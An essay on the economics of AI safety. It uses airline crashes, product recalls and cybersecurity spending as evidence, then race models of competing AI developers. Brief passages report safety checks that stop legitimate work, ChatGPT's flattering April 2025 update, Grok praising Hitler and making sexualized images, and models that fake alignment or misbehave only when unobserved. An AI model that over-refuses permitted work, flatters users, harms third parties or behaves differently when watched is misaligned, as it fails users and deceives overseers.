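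Passengers seem to forget crashes quickly. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman, whose work Rose also reviews, found that crashes had almost no effect on demand while the US government still regulated fares and routes. In 13 accidents after deregulation in 1978, the airline involved lost about 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, although the estimate was barely statistically significant. In the first two weeks after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it. Eight weeks after the crash, DC-10 bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

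After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10. Investors may have feared the regulator at least as much as a loss of reputation, and Rose argues that the evidence cannot separate the two.

Reputation may still influence airlines even if their share prices fall only slightly after a crash. Passengers know that flying carries some risk, so a single crash may not change their opinion of an airline. As Rose points out, airlines might be careful because passengers would abandon one that was much worse than expected. In that case, economists would rarely see passengers punish an airline, because the threat would be enough to keep airlines careful. But a small fall could also mean that passengers don't know which airlines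 are safe.

### Recalls of cars and drugs

A recall makes public both a fault and the company responsible, and recalls are far more common than plane crashes. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) found that shareholders of car and drug companies lost much more than the direct cost of the recalls. The car sample covered 116 major recalls by the three largest American manufacturers between 1967 and 1981. By one account, the fall in a car company's market value was nearly seven times the direct cost. If that is right, investors punish unsafe products severely enough to make some regulation unnecessary.

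Other economists soon disputed the finding for cars. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the data in a paper of the same title and found little evidence of significant losses. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, collected 119 major recalls from four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% over two days, but rose by 0.89% on the fifth and sixth days after the announcement, which wiped out the loss. Marcus and Bromiley could not tell whether this rebound was a correction by investors or chance.

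The fall in share price also varied widely between companies. On the day of a recall, Chrysler's shares fell by 1.09% and General Motors' by 0.06%, and only Chrysler's fall was statistically significant over the whole period. Chrysler was in danger of bankruptcy for part of that time, so its investors had more reason to worry about an unexpected bill.

Even a real average loss may not influence managers, because they see individual recalls instead of averages. In about 39% of the recalls Marcus and Bromiley studied, the share price did better than normal that day. In more than half, the Wall Street Journal published other news about the company on the same day. Ford's finance officer noticed that the company's shares fell on the day a jury acquitted it in a case about the Pinto's fuel tank, and rose after it announced a quarterly loss. A manager with these experiences could reasonably decide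 that share prices are a poor guide to safety.

In a second study, *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, Bromiley and Marcus (1989) used only the 91 recalls that the newspaper had not hinted at in the previous year. The losses were again concentrated at Chrysler, and in 1977 and 1978, when the federal safety agency was enforcing the rules vigorously. Bromiley and Marcus then compared the profit from selling a defective car with the loss from a recall multiplied by the chance of a recall. They concluded that investors deter defects only if enforcement is vigorous and a recall very likely, so much of the deterrence depends on the regulator.

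A more recent paper, Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (2021), models a company whose price and value drop after a recall and then recover gradually until the next defect. Jovanovic estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a company's value. This gives the company a substantial asset to protect, but reputation alone is not enough, because welfare in the model is only 26% of what an ideal policy would achieve. That policy would tax recalls and pay companies a steady subsidy, making each defect more expensive.

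Drug buyers, or the doctors who choose for them, respond strongly when they are told of a danger. In *Market Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee (2018) found that changes to the safety information on a drug's label reduced demand by 16.9% within two years. These changes come through a regulator, which reveals faults that few patients could have discovered themselves.

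Investors in drug companies have also reacted to news about other companies' products. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied the scandals that preceded stricter American drug laws in 1962. Share prices fell across the industry, although sales of other drugs did not, and European companies with little American business were unaffected. Investors probably expected stricter American regulation. If so, a scandal can cost a careful company money too. This gives the company a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but reduces the advantage of being safer than they are.

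Investors can also recover from a disaster faster than its victims do. After the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, Union Carbide's shares fell steeply. According to Bromiley, they began to rebound within 90 trading days, largely because the company had become cheap enough to attract a takeover. Few of the people who lived near the plant could punish the company by buying less from it.

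### How AI customers have behaved

The business customers quoted in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra are more interested in performance than in alignment. Cognition, Higgsfield AI, Harvey and Jane Street praise the model's code, writing, efficiency and legal work. Harvey comes closest to mentioning safety when it credits the model with pointing out unsupported assumptions. OpenAI chose these comments to promote what it calls its most aligned model, so if a customer had switched to it because of its alignment, OpenAI would probably have quoted them.

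Safety measures can also annoy customers. According to the same announcement, extra checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems. Customers notice immediately when a false alarm delays their work, but they may never learn of an attack that the checks prevented.

ChatGPT's users have both punished and rewarded flattery. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot flatter people and endorse foolish ideas. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI explained that it had begun training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that people who tried the new version in early tests had seemed to like it. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* cites the episode as a fault that internal testing missed and real use exposed. Users caught this one because the flattery became absurd, and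 a subtler version might have sold better.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a much worse scandal that July, when it praised Hitler in public posts on X. Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the US government, dropped xAI from a planned deal as a result. But within a week of the posts, xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and in September the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. Officials had presumably been working on the military contract before the posts, so the contract is weak evidence of how they judged the scandal. The September agreement is better evidence that a customer can object to a fault and still come back within months.

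Around New Year 2026, users had xAI's chatbot Grok turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. These failures were frequent, visible and easy to trace to xAI, but they mostly hurt people other than the users, who were getting the images they wanted. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. After an international outcry, during which Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, it added stricter limits on editing pictures of real people.

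## What cybersecurity shows about private spending on protection

Companies have paid to protect computers for decades, and both sides of the argument over AI safety cite the results. Software makers, like AI developers, sell products whose faults most buyers can't see, and they often leave other people to deal with the damage. For years their products were easy to attack. Some of these companies later became very good at security, largely without a law forcing them to.

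### Why software stayed insecure

In the early 1990s, banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands could usually refuse to refund a customer who reported a cash-machine withdrawal that somebody else had made. The customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying, so American banks had more to lose from fraud. They suffered much less fraud than the European banks, even though they spent less on preventing it.

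In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used this comparison in *Why Information Security is Hard* to argue that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. The European banks grew careless because complaints cost them little. A bank that pays for fraud has a reason to find out how it happens, so its security budget buys more protection. The model of care leaves out this effect because safety in the model depends only on the amount spent. But the American banks' self-interest worked so well only because the rules made them bear the losses from fraud.

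Anderson expected trouble wherever the people who can protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails. In 2000, attackers took over large numbers of poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 to protect it from a virus, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon.

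Buyers also couldn't tell good security from bad. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. If only the sellers know which is which, buyers will offer about $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so soon only bad cars are left for sale and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security has the same problem as the owners of good cars, because buyers won't pay more for quality they can't see.

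Independent testing could solve this problem, but Anderson thought it mattered who hired the testers. Under an early American scheme, the government tested the products it was going to rely on. Under the European scheme that followed, the seller paid for the test, so it could choose the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputes over products tested under a later scheme with the same flaw, and the testing was unsatisfactory in all of them. AI companies that hire their own auditors would also be tempted to choose lenient ones.

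Even a company that understood all this had a reason to put security off. People choose an operating system partly because others use it and programmers write for it, so an early lead tends to grow. Switching later is expensive. In such a market, Anderson wrote, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational. Strict security would even have made early versions of Windows less attractive, because it would have made them harder to write programs for, and Microsoft needed to win programmers over. According to Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), a company usually ignores security while it is building its market position, then adds more than customers need once it has captured the market, partly to lock them in.

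### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Let *L* be the company's loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one, and let *v* be the chance that the attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. Spending *z* lowers that chance to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses the *z* that maximizes

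[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

which is the loss it expects to avoid minus the cost of avoiding it. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company cares only about average returns, that it already has some basic security, and that each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

They found that, for two broad families of risk curves, the company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect, *v* × *L*. One family has the same shape as the curve used earlier for the $10 billion accident, where every $50 million removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If *x* is the expected loss divided by the amount that removes 63% of the risk, the best budget is ln(*x*)/*x* of the expected loss. This share is zero at *x* = 1, where protection is too expensive to be worth buying. As *x* grows, the share rises to a peak of 1/*e*, or about 37%, then falls because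 protection becomes cheap relative to the expected loss. In the earlier example *x* was 20, so a company that bore the whole loss would spend 15% of the expected loss.

An example from the other family shows how much risk a sensible company may accept. Suppose an attack is certain to come, has a 50% chance of succeeding and would cost the company $400,000 if it did, so the expected loss is $200,000. Suppose also that the first $100,000 of spending on security would halve the risk. The company does best by spending about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss, and accepting a 35% chance of a breach.

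Gordon and Loeb count only the loss "to the firm". If the same breach would also cost customers $1.2 million, the total harm is $1.6 million. The best budget for everyone is then about $183,000, which cuts the risk to 18%. The company still spends $41,000, so it can follow the 37% rule and leave twice as much risk as society would choose.

The 37% limit also does not hold in general. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves that satisfy all of the original assumptions and justify spending up to half of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he could get arbitrarily close to 100%. His curves describe threats that a company can remove almost entirely for a finite sum, so spending remains worthwhile until the threat is nearly gone. Nobody knows which curve fits alignment research. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic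 losses and the protection of national assets, partly because few people facing ruin care only about averages. Their rule is therefore unsuitable for setting a budget to prevent a loss of control.

### What breaches cost the companies that suffer them

Sasha Romanosky of RAND, a research organization, studied a private database of 12,000 cyber incidents. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost an American company about $200,000, roughly what such a company spent on information security each year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. By comparison, Romanosky cited an estimate that businesses lose 5% of revenue to fraud.

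Romanosky counted costs such as investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits. eWeek's *RAND insurance payout study hints at smaller average data breaches* compared his $200,000 with an annual total of $5.5 million from the Ponemon Institute and $150 million from Deloitte, which tried to include lost customers, stolen intellectual property and damage to the brand. These "soft" costs are real but hard to measure, which may be why the estimates differ so much.

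Romanosky concluded that companies "lack a strong incentive" to invest more in security. He also suggested that they might already be doing the right thing, in which case the government wouldn't need to push them. Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, argued in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* that it often makes business sense for companies to underspend and pay for the breaches. Romanosky's numbers fit both views. Choosing between them requires knowing how much the breaches cost everyone else, which a database of company losses can't show.

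Breaches have since become more expensive. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a later version of the same database, which holds more than 150,000 incidents. Between 2008 and 2024, the median loss rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million after adjusting for inflation, and from 0.08% to 0.65% of the company's annual revenue. A typical company's chance of having an incident within a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%. The loss figures mostly cover direct costs, so they understate the total.

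Cyentia Institute also compared companies of different sizes:

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 1 incident in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

A company with $10 billion in revenue would lose about 0.02% of it in a typical cyber incident, and one in 20 incidents would cost it 2.7% or more. Small companies can lose a much larger share. Counting companies of all sizes together, the worst 5% of incidents cost more than the victim's annual revenue.

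Because of these extreme cases, a company that plans for a typical incident may spend less on protection than is in its own interest. Over the decade to 2024, the median loss from an incident was about $600,000, but the average was $14 million. At a 9.3% annual chance of an incident, the expected loss is $56,000 a year using the median and $1.3 million using the average. The average overstates the danger to a small company because it includes some giant ones. Still, managers who have seen only ordinary breaches will tend to underestimate what a bad one could cost them.

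Share prices reflect some of the costs that Romanosky left out. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that companies lost an average of 1.1% of their market value after a breach of customers' personal data. Companies often responded by cutting the chief executive's bonus and strengthening their risk management, so decision-makers bore at least some of the loss.

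Companies suffered when attackers took consumers' financial information, but Kamiya and colleagues found little effect otherwise. The published version of the study, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), adds a model in which investors are fully informed about the risk a company is taking. In that model, a successful attack on a financially healthy company shouldn't damage its reputation, because investors learn nothing new from it. In practice, shareholders lost much more than the attack's direct cost when personal financial information was involved. Investors had presumably learned that the company was less careful, or its customers less forgiving, than they had thought. If so, a company with hidden weaknesses can enjoy an undeserved reputation until somebody attacks it.

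### What made Microsoft and Apple improve

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread rapidly through machines running Microsoft's web server. The consulting firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to the server. The following January, Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. Microsoft then stopped most work on new Windows features for about two months while its programmers searched the existing code for flaws.

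The results took longer to appear. In August 2003 another worm, Blaster, infected huge numbers of Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released a few weeks earlier. Microsoft did not turn on a firewall by default until August 2004, more than two years after Gates's memo and nine years after it released Windows 95.

Microsoft changed because its customers were suffering publicly and some of them might leave. By then it also dominated the market for operating systems, so it could survive a two-month pause that might have ruined a younger company. That fits the sequence Anderson and Moore describe, but it is less encouraging for AI, where no company yet has such a lead.

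Barak compared cybersecurity with AI while discussing *Machines of Faithful Obedience* with readers on LessWrong. Barak said that many software companies had long done just enough security work to keep their products from being obviously broken, and that Microsoft made security its top priority only after huge scandals. Barak hopes AI companies won't wait for failures on that scale, especially since AI is likely to progress faster than software did. Barak also warned against dismissing faults that appear only in artificial tests, because attacks that security practitioners once called academic have often later worked in the real world. One reader was less hopeful and expected commercial incentives to do little by default about models that only pretend to be aligned.

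Apple's iPhone is a more encouraging example. Hackers broke through the restrictions on the first model within weeks of its release in 2007. Barak writes that every generation since has been more secure than the last, and that even governments now find the phones difficult to hack. In 2016 Apple began paying outside researchers up to $200,000 for reporting flaws, and by 2025 it had raised the maximum to $2 million. Anderson and Moore thought the cost of finding a flaw was a reasonable measure of a product's security. By that measure the iPhone has probably improved a great deal, though Apple's rewards also reflect how much it can afford.

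Apple had unusually good reasons to pay for this. It makes both the phone and the operating system, so customers know whom to blame. The restrictions that keep out spyware also keep out apps that Apple hasn't approved, which protects its commission on app sales. Attackers have also kept trying to break in. In 2021 Apple sued NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware governments had used against journalists and activists, and the next year it introduced a mode for people who face that kind of attack.

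Outsiders helped improve software by publishing the flaws they found. Anderson and Moore cite research by Arora and colleagues showing that companies fixed flaws faster once they were public. Attacks increased, but the number of reported flaws fell over time. Companies found public warnings harder to ignore than private ones because both customers and attackers could read them.

Barak points out that security also benefited from some luck in mathematics. Adding one binary digit to an encryption key can double the work of an attacker who tries every key, while adding almost no work for the defender. Twenty extra digits make the attacker's job about a million times harder. If the attacker's work grew only with the square of the defender's, the defender would have to work 1,000 times harder to get the same margin, and few companies would pay for that. Nobody knows yet how quickly reliability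 improves with spending on alignment, so the same incentive might produce ample protection or very little.

### Security at AI companies

Frontier AI companies have a stronger reason to protect their model weights than most companies have to protect customer data. A thief who copies the weights gets a product that may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and a rival who gets them can catch up almost immediately. The owner therefore bears a large share of the damage, but not all of it, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack other people.

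Anthropic has recently spent a good deal on protection. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (December 1, 2026) that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks while it improved security and alignment, even though the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision, whereas Microsoft acted only after worms had attacked its software.

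Anthropic also said that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei described this as representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The number can support either side of the argument about self-interest. A company with a great deal to lose looked for its faults and fixed them, but it had accumulated thousands of them despite having the same reasons to be careful. Its incentive to find flaws may have changed less than the cost of finding them, which AI has greatly reduced.

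The number of flaws fixed also says little about how many remain. Anderson imagined a large program with a million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't match his own assumptions, but his conclusion is the same.)

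AI could eventually reverse this advantage. If both sides in Anderson's example test 100 times faster, the attacker finds about 100 flaws a year and the defender misses 37 of them, which leaves the defender worse off than before. If both test 1,000 times faster, the defender finds almost every flaw, and the attacker has less than a 5% chance of finding any that the defender missed. This assumes that the defender fixes each flaw immediately. A company that expects both sides to speed up should invest early, because the period in between could be the most dangerous.

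In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its researchers had entered Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. The intrusion fits the idea that companies guard most carefully what would hurt them most to lose, since it exposed some customers' details but not the weights. But Anthropic also had a strong interest in keeping its salaries and internal messages secret, and if Cathedral's account is right, that interest wasn't enough to protect them.

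One careful company cannot protect the public from a theft at another. Anderson and Moore compare this to a medieval city in which each family guards its own stretch of the wall. The city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch, and adding families makes it less safe. Amodei made a similar argument for legislation, saying that even if most frontier developers met a high standard, a single company that didn't could put the public at risk.

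### Feedback and patches

Attacks give security teams regular evidence of whether their defenses work. Cyentia Institute counted about 3,000 publicly reported incidents a quarter in 2024. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom have to announce themselves, so the victim learns that its defenses failed and roughly what the failure cost. Managers who want to cut the security budget can also see recent attacks on competitors.

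Spies who want to stay hidden provide much less evidence than ransom gangs do. Reported incidents stopped rising for several years in the mid-2010s, and the Cyentia Institute attributes this partly to attackers becoming more discreet. An AI system that misbehaves only when nobody is watching would be more like a spy than a ransom gang.

Software companies can also sell imperfect products because they can patch them later. The first victims of an attack are harmed, but everyone who installs the patch in time avoids the same attack. This works tolerably well when the first victims are few and can recover, but it would not work for an AI catastrophe that reached everyone at once. Programmers can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code, whereas a fault in an AI model may be spread across billions of numbers, so its developer may not know what to patch. And once somebody has stolen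 a model's weights, the developer can fix its own copy but not the thief's.

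## How racing changes spending on safety

A company that would lose a great deal in an accident may still skip a safeguard if the delay from adding it would let a rival win the market. The model of care leaves this out because it assumes each company has no rivals. Economists study races using games, mathematical models in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

### Two companies and one prize

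Suppose two companies are competing to build a system. The winner will earn 100 and the loser nothing. Each can be careful or go fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast company beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each fast company also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

A company that goes fast against a careful rival can therefore expect a payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, while the rival can expect 18.

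| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 each | A gets 18, B gets 72 |
| A goes fast | A gets 72, B gets 18 | 40 each |

A company gains 22 by going fast, whatever its rival does. So both go fast, and each ends up with 40 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It happens even though both companies judge the danger correctly and count their own losses in full.

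Self-interest is enough to keep both companies careful if a disaster is likely enough. When each fast company adds more than 37.5 points of risk, going fast against a careful rival is worth less than 0.625 × 80 = 50, which is what being careful against that rival is worth. Being careful is then also better against a fast rival. Self-interest is also enough if each company would lose enough besides the prize in a disaster. At 10 points of risk, a further loss of 220 cancels the gain of 22 from going fast, and if the loss is larger, both stay careful. But a company can lose 220 only if it has other assets worth more than twice the prize, so the judgment-proof problem applies here too.

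As the technology gets more dangerous, the chance of disaster rises until both companies choose to be careful, then drops to zero. If each company that goes fast adds 37 percentage points of risk, both still go fast and a disaster is 74% likely. At 38 points, both are careful and the risk is zero.

The race also stops if speed doesn't help much. A company that could beat a careful rival only 55% of the time would expect 49.5 from going fast, less than the 50 it gets by being careful. The same happens if the runner-up would get 41 of the 100, perhaps because customers use both products. Economists disagree about how much the runner-up in AGI would get. A RAND report contrasts the view that rivals would invest and imitate until an early lead disappeared with the view that AGI could make the lead permanent.

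### Skill, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work on AI races builds on. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

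Suppose *n* teams are racing and none knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team at safety level *s* lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, because it already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning and would now win with a more dangerous system. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*). If that is more than 1, teams choose full safety. So teams are more careful when skill matters more (higher *µ*), and less careful when there are more of them (higher *n*) or they are more hostile (higher *e*).

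Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own skill, or everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing how skilled the teams are can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close. But when hostility between teams is low and skill matters little, making everyone's skill public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

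These results depend heavily on *e*. Most executives would surely prefer a rival's success to a disaster that kills them, so *e* should be well below 1 for companies. It may be closer to 1 for two governments that each fear domination by the other. The teams also choose their safety levels once and cannot react to one another afterwards, which strongly affects the finding about information.

### Cheaper computing and more competitors

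A company with more computing power could use it for safety, for performance or for both. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled companies that buy computing power and divide it between the two. A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of the industry's total performance. Safety work improves the odds of avoiding a disaster, but higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe. A 1% rise in performance worsens those odds by *θ*%, so *θ* measures how much the two goals conflict.

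Suppose a company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and quadruples its computing for both safety and performance. Suppose also that quadrupling either budget doubles what it produces, other things being equal. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve to about 12.7 to 1 and the risk falls from 10% to 7%. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds worsen to 6.4 to 1 and the risk rises to nearly 14%. The threshold is *θ* = 1 in this example, and more generally it is the ratio of how well safety scales with computing to how well performance does. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when identical companies choose their budgets in response to each other. Cheaper computing makes a race safer if *θ* is below the threshold and more dangerous if it is above.

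The conflict can even disappear. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was fast but unsafe, so *θ* could be negative there. Narayanan and Kapoor have this situation in mind when they rely on the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise argues that fierce competition will lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because that work is hard to separate from improving the product. But it argues that companies neglect research on catastrophic tail risks, which takes longer to produce benefits than the race allows.

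Subsidizing the company that takes disasters more seriously can backfire, because its rival may cut safety to keep up, and the careful company may not be able to compensate. Subsidizing the less careful company sometimes works better, because it relieves the pressure on the company most likely to neglect safety. A subsidy so large that no other company can compete can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, provided the winner doesn't value extra performance for its own sake. Jensen and colleagues reached these conclusions by solving the game on a computer for many sets of numbers, so there may be exceptions among the numbers they didn't try.

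In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that if more companies divide the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The companies race at an expected loss only if there are more than a critical number of them.

The two-company example can produce this too. Suppose a disaster costs each company 210 on top of the lost prize. If both go fast, each can expect 40 − 0.2 × 210 = −2. A company that became careful would expect 18 − 0.1 × 210 = −3, and one that left the race would expect −21, since its rival could still cause the disaster. So both keep going fast, although each would expect 50 if both were careful.

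The critical number also determines whether extra resources help. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few companies, they may also leave more for safety, according to an article on the paper by UChicago Harris (2026). In the article, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This is consistent with Jensen and colleagues' view that one well-funded leader can be safer than a close contest. Limiting competitors would also mean giving up some benefits of competition, such as the outside scrutiny that Barak values.

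### Whether greater danger stops the race

The threat of a larger disaster doesn't always make companies more cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition makes companies deploy AGI as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Making the catastrophe larger widens the range of conditions under which this happens.

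The two-company example gives a similar result if the first company to go fast creates the whole 10-point risk and the second adds nothing. If its rival is already going fast, a company gets 45 by doing the same and 18 by being careful. The disaster is equally likely either way, so its size doesn't affect the choice. But if the rival is careful, the company's own speed creates the risk, and a further loss above 220 from a disaster is enough to keep it careful. Two careful companies would then stay careful and two fast ones would stay fast, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

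In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which two companies can change speed at any time and see each other do it. Safety knowledge improves at a constant rate *g*, slower than a company's top speed of 1. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

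What happens depends on the risk from racing, expressed as an average rate:

- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the companies race.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium.
- Between those values, they may do either.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profit when both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper limit is the extra growth one company gets by racing when its rival's speed is fixed. It is larger because part of that gain comes at the rival's expense. If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but each would still race if its rival were certain to race.

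Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. With a constant risk of 0.9 beyond the safe level, the companies no longer race regardless of each other. They have less to gain from exceeding the safe speed because it is close to their maximum speed.

This is one of the more encouraging results for people who rely on self-interest, because the companies in the model care only about profit and a disaster costs them only their future profits. But the result depends on where the companies start. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, waiting for the research to catch up costs too much, and the leader keeps racing.

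The companies also have to see what their rivals are doing. In the original two-company example, a company that goes fast against a careful rival gets 72, but only 40 if the rival immediately speeds up too. If its payoff rises evenly from 40 to 72 the later the rival responds, the company gains by breaking away only when the rival fails to respond during the first 31% of the race. Frontier AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, which gives them time to build a lead that nobody else can see. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk is between the two limits, a long enough delay before rivals can see such a lead can make restraint impossible. When the risk is above the upper limit, restraint can survive any delay.

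*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that a company can stop developing but never restart. A company continues if another month of progress would raise its profits by 5% while its rival stood still, and would add a 3% risk of ruin. It would stop once the monthly risk exceeded the gain. If each company can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond that point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

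If each company would be slow enough to detect that the other had stopped, the companies may never stop, and disaster is then certain. The same can happen if each thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt a company to wait for its rival to stop first.

More information about rivals makes the race safer in some models and more dangerous in others. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so they can use the information only to judge how much safety they can maintain while staying competitive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies learn what their rivals are doing while there is still time to respond. An AI company that published its test scores would mostly reveal its strength, while letting rivals check how much computing power it was using for training would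 reveal its speed, which rivals need to know for mutual restraint to work.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies a race among three AI companies. The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slowing down gives safety research more time but also means spending longer with each dangerous model. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three.

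The three companies go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. They are competing for a commercial prize, which a company is more likely to win if it finishes early. Each company also ignores its two rivals' losses from a catastrophe, so it counts only a third of the industry's loss. Gan compares these two effects by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. The danger here is cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when risks are small.

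A racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. The company requires 0.25 points because it wants its profits sooner, 0.5 because it ignores its rivals' losses and 7.5 because it is competing with them. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone to maximize their combined value, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

Gan then removes the forces one at a time:

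| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored losses only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan leaves out the harm to everyone else, so the common rule serves only the companies. In this scenario, then, three selfish companies would take nearly four times as long if they could hold one another to it.

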